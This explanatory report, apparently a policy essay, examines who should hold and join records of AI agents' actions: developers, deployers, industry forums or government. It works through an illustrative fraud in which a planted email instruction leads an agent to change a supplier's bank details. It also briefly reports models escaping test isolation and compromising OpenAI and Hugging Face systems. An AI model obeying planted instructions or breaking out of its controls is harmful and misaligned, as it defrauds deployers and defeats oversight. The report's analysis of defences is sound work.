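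Sometimes a company does not know that it is a deployer. According to SecurityBrief US, Google described an attacker who used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services, and set up computers there to run the attacker's work. Even a complete record of the agents the company had approved would omit any agents the attacker ran. Stolen API keys cause a related problem, because the owner's logs cover only its own agents and contain no trace of requests that a thief makes from another machine. Comparing those logs with the developer's would expose the theft quickly, because the developer's would include thousands of requests that the owner never sent.

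Even the model name in a deployer's log may be wrong. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering. Some of the requests included working passwords and internal code from large Chinese companies. Those customers could have logged every call and still not have known which developer had their data.

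The most serious objection is that the deployer may be the wrongdoer. The dating-app studio knew the purpose of every task, controlled every credential and understood how its models fitted together. It probably had the fullest record of anyone, but it had also designed the apps to hide their payment arrangements from the companies that run the app stores. The buyer in Moscow knew exactly where the magnetometers were going. A rule that the deployer should hold the joined record would have given both records to the people with the most reason to conceal them.

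### Knowledge of the model or knowledge of the task

The disagreement is partly about which kind of knowledge matters more. The developer knows what the model read, how it reasoned and whether the same thing is happening to other customers. The deployer knows who asked for the work, what the rules were and whether the result was wanted. If the main danger is a dishonest customer, as in most of the developers' threat reports, knowledge of the model is more useful because the customer will not volunteer what it knows about the task. If an honest company's agent has made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, knowledge of the task is usually needed to tell a legitimate action from a harmful one. The purchasing fraud is an example of the second case, so the manufacturer would have the more useful knowledge, provided it had turned on its logging.

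Each company also has an interest in what the record shows. For a developer, a record of the purchasing fraud is evidence that its model obeyed a stranger's email. For the manufacturer, it is evidence that someone let two agents change a supplier's bank details and pay the new account with no person involved. Either company could protect itself without falsifying anything. The developer could let its copy expire after 30 days, and the manufacturer could decide in advance to log little.

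A developer's interests can influence what it chooses to investigate and publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI banned. One used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other wrote posts against US tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI connected it to accounts on X that claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, which OpenAI says is entirely false. None of the accounts making that claim appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI based the connection on public behaviour, such as reposting the same messages.

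OpenAI may well be right on every point, and it acknowledged that the campaigns drew little attention. But it was investigating attacks on its own reputation and on the data centres its industry depends on, using records that only it could search. Outsiders could check the posts on X but had to take OpenAI's word for what was in the ChatGPT accounts. The manufacturer's supplier would be in the same position if it asked why nobody had paid its invoice. The answer would depend on which records the two companies, each with something to lose, had chosen to keep and were willing to show.

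## The case for a common body run by industry or government

Suppose the 41 companies that received the fraudster's emails used models from five developers instead of one. Each developer would have about eight of the emails among its customers' prompts. All the money might go to the same account, but only the receiving bank would know that, and it would have no reason to connect the payments with AI agents. Someone with information from the developers, the companies and the bank could make the connection. This is the main argument for a common body, and it holds whether industry or government runs the body.

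The argument for a common body is stronger when no company would find anything suspicious on its own, as with the marketplace sellers' pricing agents. Showing that the agents were reacting to one another would require records from several sellers.

Accidents can cross company boundaries too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) also gives Hugging Face's account of what appears to be the same intrusion, in which an autonomous agent reached the company's production systems and got into some internal datasets and credentials. An investigator would need to learn from OpenAI what it had asked its models to do and from Hugging Face what the intruder had touched.

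A single company can sometimes act across company boundaries without a common body. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google described how her company took down IPIDEA, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The takedown disrupted more than 500 threat actors, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. But few companies have Google's reach, and even Google can't make a bank disclose who owns an account.

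### Three designs

The designs for a common body differ mainly in how much information leaves each company, and when.

In an exchange of warnings, each company keeps its own records and tells the others when it finds a threat. The first developer to spot the fraudster's planted instruction would circulate the wording, and the other four would search their own prompts for it. The companies would share very little customer data, and the warning could arrive in time to protect some of the 41 companies. But someone would still have to notice the first email, and the exchange would not produce a combined record. It also would not help in the marketplace, where no seller has anything to warn the others about.

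A central store would collect the records themselves. Companies would send it copies of their logs of agents' actions, and its staff would look for patterns that no member had noticed, such as dozens of suppliers' bank details changing to the same account in one week. This is the only one of the designs that joins records before anyone suspects harm. It would also put a great deal of confidential business information in one place, and its staff would still have to work out which records belonged together. The closest precedents are banks' pooling schemes and the US stock market's audit trail.

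An investigating authority would hold no records until something went wrong. It could then demand them from everyone involved, much as air-accident investigators do, and make the receiving bank identify the holder of the fraudster's account. It would act too late to stop the payment, and perhaps too late to obtain the developer's logs, which are deleted after 30 days, unless someone had required the developer to keep them longer.

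The EU's code of practice for AI developers includes a small part of this design. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, developers who sign the code must report to the authorities the chain of events that led to a serious incident. But the developer writes the report, so it can include other companies' actions only if the developer knows about them.

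### How the Frontier Model Forum shares warnings

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, runs the main exchange of warnings among developers of the most capable models. Its mandate included setting up trusted ways to share information about AI safety. Members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum also tested briefings on material that members had already published. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

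In March 2025, every member signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data that a model learns from.
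- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods and the technical signs of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

The six participating companies are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange warnings and findings. A member might send the others a jailbreak or a description of an attacker's methods, but none of the categories of shared information requires a log of what a customer's agent did. In the purchasing fraud, the planted instruction might count as a vulnerability because it is an input designed to misdirect a model. But the Forum concentrates on large risks to national security and public safety,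 so a $38,000 theft would probably fall outside its scope. The manufacturer, its email service and its bank are not members, so they would not receive the warning directly.

The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and detecting misuse. None of them covers deciding who is responsible for a harm. This omission is understandable, since few companies would volunteer a finding that a rival could use to blame them, but it means the exchange does far more to prevent harm than to hold anyone accountable for it.

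It is hard to tell how much the exchange has prevented. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. By May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms, but it did not give the number of warnings, say which members had contributed them, or describe an attack that a warning had stopped. The Future of Life Institute had earlier called the details of implementation and use unclear, and these updates only partly answer that criticism.

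The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier developers. That would help against operations that use several American models, but less against campaigns whose operators run downloaded models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

### Cooperation against the copying of models

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The companies planned to work together to detect such campaigns and report them publicly, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security.

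Distillation is a good test of the case for a common body because an operator can spread its questions over thousands of accounts at several developers, so that each developer sees only part of the campaign. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said at the June hearing that the information needed to counter distillation was spread across many companies. Developers would learn more from signs such as unusual patterns of questions if they could compare them.

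Yet two months after the announcement, the cooperation was still limited. Meserole testified that the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" because of competition law. Its members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, so each decided alone how to respond.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum argues in its May brief that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continuously exchange what they learn. Incident reporting begins with a particular event and usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, often because the law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, and the affected developer's own staff usually lead it.

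A warning about the planted text could have prevented the manufacturer's loss, and a report to an authority could have started an investigation, but neither would have put the payment on hold. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

The brief also explains why companies hold back information. They worry that what they share will lead to a regulatory penalty, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit, and they are often unsure what the law allows them to share. The Forum is particularly concerned about sharing that triggers a duty to report. If telling other developers about a near miss required a company to file a formal report, it might tell nobody. The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time to find the cause of an incident, and precise definitions of a reportable incident so that a flood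 of minor reports doesn't hide the serious ones.

These are reasonable concerns, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would have fewer duties under narrow definitions and longer deadlines. The argument for narrow definitions is especially hard to sustain when a chain of agents' actions spans several companies. If each company sees only an ordinary step, perhaps none has an incident that meets the threshold.

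### What the law protects

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, because companies that exchange details of prices or customers can use them to avoid competing. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. According to FDD, the agencies made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. Information about a jailbreak would rarely do either, but a log of agents' work could show who a developer's customers are and how heavily they use its models. A store of records that rivals could search would therefore be much riskier than an exchange of warnings.

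Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law hinders joint work on AI safety and security. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

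AI companies have also asked for a broad exemption that would let them agree to slow development. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public support for a slowdown. Agreeing to slow down is very different from passing on a warning about an attack, but the lawsuit may make companies' lawyers more cautious about any meeting between rivals.

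Companies that share information about cyber threats have firmer protection, at least for now. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from competition claims and some other lawsuits when they share threat information as it prescribes, and exempts that information from public disclosure. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that companies must first remove personal information. The Act does not specifically mention AI. It would probably cover the address of a website that attackers use, but much of a complete record of an agent's work is not a sign of any attack.

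The Act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Congress has already let it lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House's defence bill would renew it for ten years but the Senate's would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop what he regards as federal interference with free speech.

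Nobody has good evidence of how much sharing depends on the Act. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that expiry could cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote that article, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an organisation through which security companies share intelligence. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that by October Daniel had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. The staffer's figure was a guess, and the lapses have not confirmed it. Daniel's observation is still compatible with it, because the Act was in force for most of that period and companies may have expected Congress to restore it.

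### Proposals for a government body

In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed that the Department of Homeland Security should run a centre through which companies could warn each other and the government about AI threats. Its name would be the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. In February 2026, a senior federal cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for setting it up, and no launch seems to have been announced since.

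Meanwhile, the government has created other groups. In July 2026, it brought AI developers together with providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, to share information about software flaws that AI systems had found. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a way to coordinate repairs, not a record of what agents do. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI firms and infrastructure operators. EconoTimes reports that Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted no rule.

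Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI and former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has made one of the most detailed proposals for a permanent government body. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that companies can see how people try to misuse their models, while intelligence agencies have classified information on who is trying to build weapons and how. Without a way to combine this information, developers have to guess which requests are dangerous, and the government may not learn that someone is making them. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would have secure computers and staff with security clearances, and would start with biological risks.

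Companies would send the centre suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and findings about what models can do. Hersman excludes "identifiable user logs" and proprietary information. The centre could warn a developer that a hostile state was seeking a particular kind of help, but it would not have a combined record of everything an agent had done for a named customer. Few people seem to argue publicly for the government to hold such detailed records. Even the compulsory sharing option that CRS describes, which could apply to cloud providers and security firms, covers information about cyber threats, not complete logs.

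### Whether members would share what hurts them

One objection to a common body is that its members will share only what suits them. A developer whose model follows instructions hidden in invoices may prefer to fix the problem quietly, and outsiders can't tell how many warnings a company has withheld.

Supporters reply that companies often stay silent out of fear, and that the right rules can remove that fear. Hersman would bar the use of shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and would protect good-faith participants from liability. Companies would also get classified intelligence about who is targeting their models, which they can't obtain elsewhere. The Forum relies on a similar exchange of benefits and on limits to how members use each other's findings. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* adds that an earlier effort showed "fierce competitors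 would cooperate on security when government convenes them with purpose".

The cooperation on distillation supports part of this reply. Copying costs the developers money, so they had good reason to pool what they knew, and by Meserole's account legal uncertainty held them back. Clearer law would probably help in such cases. But outsiders carry out distillation, and a company willing to share evidence of it would not necessarily share evidence of its own mistakes.

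A body set up to serve its members may also fail to warn outsiders. In May 2000, an information-sharing organisation for financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU computer virus hours before the US government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. CNAS uses the case to argue for legal protection. Most companies that use AI agents will never belong to a developers' forum, so its warnings may not reach them.

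Requiring companies to share information would deal more directly with selective sharing, but it conflicts with the protections that make voluntary sharing attractive. A company would have a reason to tell the common body less if regulators could use everything it said. But if regulators could use none of it, the body might know about the planted instruction and not be allowed to help the manufacturer's unpaid supplier.

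## The case against a single joined record

A common body with a central store would collect most of its information before anyone knew what the information was for. Some people would instead leave each record with the company that made it and join records only for a specific reason, such as an unpaid supplier. Others trust records less and would limit what agents can do, so that a harmful chain of actions fails at one step whether or not anyone can see the other steps.

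### Joining records only when there is cause

The idea of leaving records in place owes a lot to *Visibility into AI Agents*, in which Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked at ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They don't argue directly against a central store, and they call for more study of their proposals before anyone adopts them. But most of what they propose would work without such a store:

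- An agent identifier tells other people and systems that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image, or a line of text attached to a request.
- Real-time monitoring checks what an agent is doing as it happens, and can pause or block an action.
- Activity logs record some of what goes into and comes out of an agent. The company that runs the agent can keep one, and so can each service the agent uses.

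Real-time monitoring doesn't require anyone to store the agent's history. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes abusive messages without keeping a copy of the chat. Such monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a cap on spending, because the monitor has to detect the problem as it happens.

An identifier can also point to an "agent card", a file that might list the agent's underlying model, its permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If the public reported an agent for running scams, a regulator could look up its card and ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

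Chan and colleagues suggest limiting investigators' access by varying both the detail (summary statistics, records without names, or records with names) and the quantity (every record, approved searches only, or particular records on request). To see a named user's records, an investigator might have to show a compelling need or persuade an independent adjudicator.

Suppose the unpaid supplier complains after 20 days, while the developer still has its logs. The accounts system's history shows that the second agent changed the bank details. If that agent passed on the identifier of the purchasing agent that asked for the change, the history shows that too. The purchasing agent's card lists the accounts manager and the model's developer. The manufacturer asks the developer for the few requests that carried the identifier that morning, and the police ask the receiving bank who owns the account.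 The developer might hand over a dozen log entries, and nobody outside the manufacturer would see its other invoices.

This depends on the identifier surviving each handover between systems, which it may not, and on the records still existing. Chan and colleagues say that logs may have to outlast the agent by a long time, because some harms appear late. So even if records stay where they are, the developer, the cloud host and the manufacturer might all have to store more of them than they do now.

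### Agents that people run themselves

Most of these measures rely on the company that serves the agent or its model, because that company can see everything that goes in and out. If the manufacturer downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, there would be no such company. Chan and colleagues offer two substitutes.

Cloud companies could look for very large deployments and ask those customers to prove that they use identifiers or keep logs, but a single purchasing agent would be far too small to attract attention. The services that agents use could also turn away any agent without an identifier. Chan's shorter summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, published under the same title, gives the example of a bank that requires a digital signature unique to each agent. This requirement would apply to the manufacturer wherever it ran its agent, since the agent can't pay anyone without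 a bank.

An agent could still avoid the check by using the bank's website as a person would. The bank could ask for proof of a human's identity before a risky action, but then it would have to cope with forged and stolen documents.

Much of the paper's discussion of these substitutes is about the harm they could do. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so Chan and colleagues think monitoring all of those companies' customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved companies, people might have to use an agent that logged far too much or worked badly in their language.

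Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or having courts consider them when deciding who is liable. They also suggest free certification modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. They concede that voluntary standards may neither deter nor reveal malicious use. This is a serious weakness for catching fraud, because fraudsters have a strong reason not to adopt such standards.

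### Agent identifiers since 2024

Agent identifiers have since become commercial products, but there is no agreement on what they should identify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes several rival models. One treats the agent like any other software and labels it with its model, provider and version. Another derives the agent's identity from the session of the user it works for. A third gives each running copy of the agent its own identifier, valid everywhere.

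In the manufacturer's case, the bank could learn from the label what kind of agent had ordered the payment, but not whom it was acting for. An identity derived from the accounts manager's session would show whom the agent was acting for, but might not distinguish between two copies of the agent working for the same manager. The third model could distinguish between the copies if the email service, the accounts system and the bank all recognised the same kind of identifier.

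Existing standards probably would not have verified the purchasing agent's authority. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found that none covered an agent's identity from beginning to end. They rated only one entry as ready for use, a pair of related standards called WIMSE and SPIFFE, which give each running program a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves that a trusted program is making a request, but not that the program has permission to make it. OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act on a user's account in another, handles a single handover of authority well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying authority across several. The purchasing agent's request passed through a second agent before it reached the accounts system.

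Few companies use even the existing methods of identifying agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Deciding whether an agent is still the same agent is also hard. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, points out that two agents can use the same model but behave very differently because they have different instructions, and that attackers can reuse a trusted agent's identity in a setting where nobody should trust it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and rechecking them at every critical operation. These checks would expose an agent that someone had tampered with, but they would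 not have caught the purchasing fraud, because the planted email changed neither the code nor the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common practice for identifying agents and controlling their access. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how businesses could do this. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that agents need their own identifiers, bound to the user or system operating them, and that businesses can already do much of this with existing standards. Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, would carry the original authority along a chain of agents and help ensure that it narrows at each handover. Consumer agents are harder to identify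 when they log in with the user's own password.

NIST followed this in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The demonstration was still only planned in November, according to Galluzzo's conference talk notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Government agencies have the same problem. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the official in its title, said agencies had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities.

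Meanwhile, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that agent platforms and security products increasingly issue identifiers, each in its own format. A central issuer may not be necessary, since *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes cryptographic identifiers that are unique worldwide without one. The same paper observes that agents rarely disclose everything a system knows about their identity, which is good for privacy but gives an investigator less to match. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) still lists delegation chains, privacy-preserving identification and the withdrawal of identifiers as research problems, and says that questions of authority matter most when agents deal with other organisations. Joining records on demand would also need identifiers most in those dealings.

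### Limiting what an agent can do

Limiting agents' powers would reduce the need for a single joined record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, recommends matching the control to the risk of each action. An agent could do low-risk reading with a narrow login and a log entry. Riskier operations would need a check by the service or gateway involved, and payments, deletions and permission changes would need fresh approval from the person the agent works for.

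To guard against planted instructions like the one in the purchasing fraud, the review proposes that once an agent reads untrusted material, it should be unable to make changes in that session until someone authorises it again.

The table shows how that rule and some simpler limits would have worked for the manufacturer. The dollar amounts and waiting times are illustrative.

| Limit | Effect on the $38,000 fraud | Weakness |
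|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent cannot request changes to bank details | Stops it | Staff have to handle every genuine change |
| A person approves payments above $25,000 | Might stop it | The invoice matches a real order, so the person may well approve it; a smaller invoice would avoid the check |
| Payments to a changed account wait five days | Stops it only if someone uses the time to check | The supplier may not miss the money for weeks |
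| The agent needs fresh authorisation to make changes after reading an outside email | Might stop it | The agent reads such emails all day, so staff get a great many requests |
| A person phones the supplier before new bank details take effect | Stops it, if the caller uses a number already on file | A call to a number in the email would reach the fraudster |

The phone call is probably the best of these, and it needs no joined record. The accounts system only has to detect a request to change a supplier's bank details. It makes no difference whether the request began with a planted email, a confused agent or a dishonest employee, so nobody has to reconstruct the chain of events to stop it.

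Human approval is less dependable when requests are frequent. NIST warns of consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which thieves send repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. A manager who sees "Update supplier details?" for the thirtieth time that day will probably click yes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends showing the exact action and the sources that influenced it. The manager would then see that the new account number came from the small print of an email.

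But the system can only show this if it has kept track of the email. The rule about untrusted material likewise requires a record that the agent has read an outside message. The more sophisticated limits therefore depend on a small joined record of their own. That record can stay inside the manufacturer and cover only the last few steps, so it is much less intrusive than a central store, but the need for it means that limits are not a complete substitute for linking.

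### A fraud that stays within every limit

Suppose the manufacturer and 1,999 other companies adopt sensible limits. A person must approve any payment above $25,000, staff phone a supplier before entering new bank details, and each company holds the first payment to a new account for five days. They all let their agents pay invoices below $500 without a purchase order, because checking each one would cost more than it saved.

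A fraudster registers a company, opens a bank account in its name, and sends all 2,000 companies a $480 invoice for a listing in a trade directory. The emails contain no hidden instructions. When staff phone to check the bank details, someone answers and confirms them. After a five-day wait, 600 agents pay the invoice, and the fraudster collects $288,000.

None of the agents broke a rule, and few of the companies will investigate a loss of $480. The fraudster's bank sees hundreds of firms making small payments, as it would for any genuine directory. The sign of fraud is that 600 companies paid for listings they had not ordered, and nobody can see that from one company's records. Joining records on demand would not help either, because no one has a reason to ask for it.

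A company could stop this fraud by requiring a purchase order for everything. But its staff would then have to process one for every $30 box of labels, and the fraudster could move on to less strict companies. Some fraud can stay below any threshold, and lowering the threshold takes more of honest users' time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar gap within a single organisation. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an email, and still do damage by doing one after the other. Some newer systems check the sequence of actions as well as each action. But the review found no mechanism that used the original task to limit what an agent could learn by combining sources it was allowed to read. Checks on individual calls would miss such a violation, leaving it to be found in a later audit.

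### What a central store would expose

A central store could find the directory fraud by searching for new suppliers that many companies had paid without an order. But it would have to hold purchasing records from all 2,000 companies, and those records would show what each company pays for its parts, which suppliers it is dropping, and perhaps when it is short of cash.

Records of personal agents could be even more revealing. Chan and colleagues point out that as agents take over more of what people do, information about agents becomes information about their users. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of what agents do passes through the companies that run them. The log of an agent that books appointments and answers email could reveal a user's illness or job search.

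The store would also attract thieves. A complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access rights, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such a log a high-value target. NIST says that organisations often leave API keys and access tokens unprotected in their logs. Someone who stole a few weeks of agents' records might get working keys and tokens for the companies' systems and a history of their business. Companies could remove the keys and tokens before sending their logs, but only if they knew where to look.

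A joined record would give its holder power over everyone in it, even if nobody ever broke into it. Chan and colleagues worry that governments and companies could use agents' records for unjustified surveillance, and Chan also raises the improper sale of personal data. Commercial uses could be subtler. For example, a developer that held the record could see which customers were trying a rival's model and offer a discount only to them.

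### Restricted access and encrypted analysis

Supporters of a central store can reply that even its holder's access could be restricted. The restrictions Chan and colleagues suggest could apply here too, with analysts working from totals or unnamed records until an adjudicator agreed to release a name. There is also some precedent for identifying only larger participants. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a set volume so it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

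Encrypted analysis goes further, because it lets organisations calculate a joint answer without showing each other their data. Banks have tested versions of it. The 2,000 companies could use it to find bank accounts that more than 100 of them had paid without an order. The only output would be a short list of account numbers, so nobody would see what another company pays for parts. For a question like this one, encryption removes most of the privacy objection and leaves much less data exposed to theft.

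Investigators have to know what to ask before they can query encrypted records, though. Those who don't yet know what the fraud looks like will want to browse, and the encryption prevents that. Removing names is also less effective for agents' logs than for tables of figures, because the text of a task can be enough to identify a company. For example, an order for an unusual valve, delivered to a particular town, may identify the buyer. And to get anyone's money back, someone must eventually learn who owns the account.

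Neither safeguard removes the problem of power. Whoever approves the searches can approve a bad one, and a later government or board can loosen the rules once the records exist. Joining records on demand has a milder form of the same problem, because a regulator that could assemble any agent's record would in effect hold it, even if it stored nothing. But the regulator would have to send each company a request, which the company could refuse or challenge in court. The holder of a central store could search it without anyone else's cooperation, and the companies whose records it contains might never find out.

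## Can records from separate systems be linked? Evidence from distributed tracing

Someone has to work out which records belong to the same action chain, whether a central store holds them all or a regulator requests them case by case. Engineers at large internet companies face a similar problem. One tap in an app can start work in hundreds of separate programs, called services, and when the result is slow or wrong, an engineer has to find the service responsible. The usual method is distributed tracing, in which the software gives each request an identifier and includes it in every call between services.

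### How tracing follows a request

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010), published by Google, was probably the first account of a large tracing system in everyday use. According to the paper, a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services built by different teams, and even Google's most experienced engineers often guessed wrong about which part had made a search slow.

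Google's system, Dapper, records each piece of work as a span, which has a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It follows a request in four steps:

1. When the request arrives, the software creates a trace identifier, a random number that every record of the request will share, and opens the first span.
2. A program that calls another service sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier along with the call.
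3. The second service opens a new span and records the caller's span as its parent.
4. Each machine writes its spans to a local file. A collector gathers the files, puts all the spans with the same trace identifier together, and uses the parent links to arrange them.

If the manufacturer had traced both of its agents, the purchasing fraud might have produced these spans:

| Span | Parent | Work |
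|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The purchasing agent starts on the week's invoices |
| 2 | 1 | It reads the supplier's email |
| 3 | 1 | It asks the second agent to change the bank details |
| 4 | 3 | The second agent edits the supplier file |
| 5 | 1 | The purchasing agent approves the invoice |
| 6 | 1 | It orders the payment |

An investigator could immediately see that the edit in span 4 came from the purchasing agent's request. But nothing connects span 2 to span 3, although the email prompted the request. Parent links show only which operation called which, whereas the email influenced the agent through the text its model was reading.

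The trace might not contain the new account number either. Dapper stored the names of operations but, for privacy reasons, not their contents, unless a programmer added a note. Records typically reached Google's central store in under 15 seconds, though some took hours. These delays are short enough for an investigation, but perhaps too long to stop the payment.

### A common format

Tracing across different companies' software needs an agreed format. *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines a line of text called traceparent that travels with a web request. It contains a version number, a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the caller's span, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the request. A tracing tool that receives a traceparent must also send one with any requests that follow.

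OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies software for producing traces and a shared vocabulary for describing the work in them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has terms for creating an agent, invoking it and running a tool. A span can include the agent's name, version and identifier, and the conversation's identifier. Recording the messages is optional, so the manufacturer could follow the conventions and still have no copy of the planted instruction.

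OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for agents is unfinished. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of record, lists changes to the generative AI terms in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. The project gave these terms their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the project had made no official release there and still labelled the terms "Development". A company that builds its audit records on the current field names may have to translate them later.

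Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Its July 2026 revision standardized the names of the fields that hold trace identifiers. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now follow a tool call from the agent's program to the tool and on to whatever the tool calls next. Software looks for an exact match, and according to the MCP proposal behind the change, traces would break if some programmers added a prefix to the field names and others did not. The same revision removed MCP's session number, so any log that relied on it to group an agent's calls now needs another way to group them.

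Developers still have to use these fields. *Server Context*, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), explains that the official Ruby software kit passes the identifiers through unchanged but does no tracing itself. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of MCP's Python package passes them on automatically, while version 1 needs patches to its internal code.

Even if the identifiers matched, the records would also be stored separately, the manufacturer's spans in its own database and the accounts provider's in another. An investigator could use the shared identifier to ask the accounts provider for exactly the right entries, but would still depend on the provider to hand them over.

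### Where identifiers get lost

Even a company with a mature tracing system loses many links. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by TikTok employees, reports that 673 of the 1,133 services in a July 2025 snapshot of a large video platform had at least one place where the identifier disappeared. Such breaks are easy to miss because the request still succeeds and the ordinary software tests still pass.

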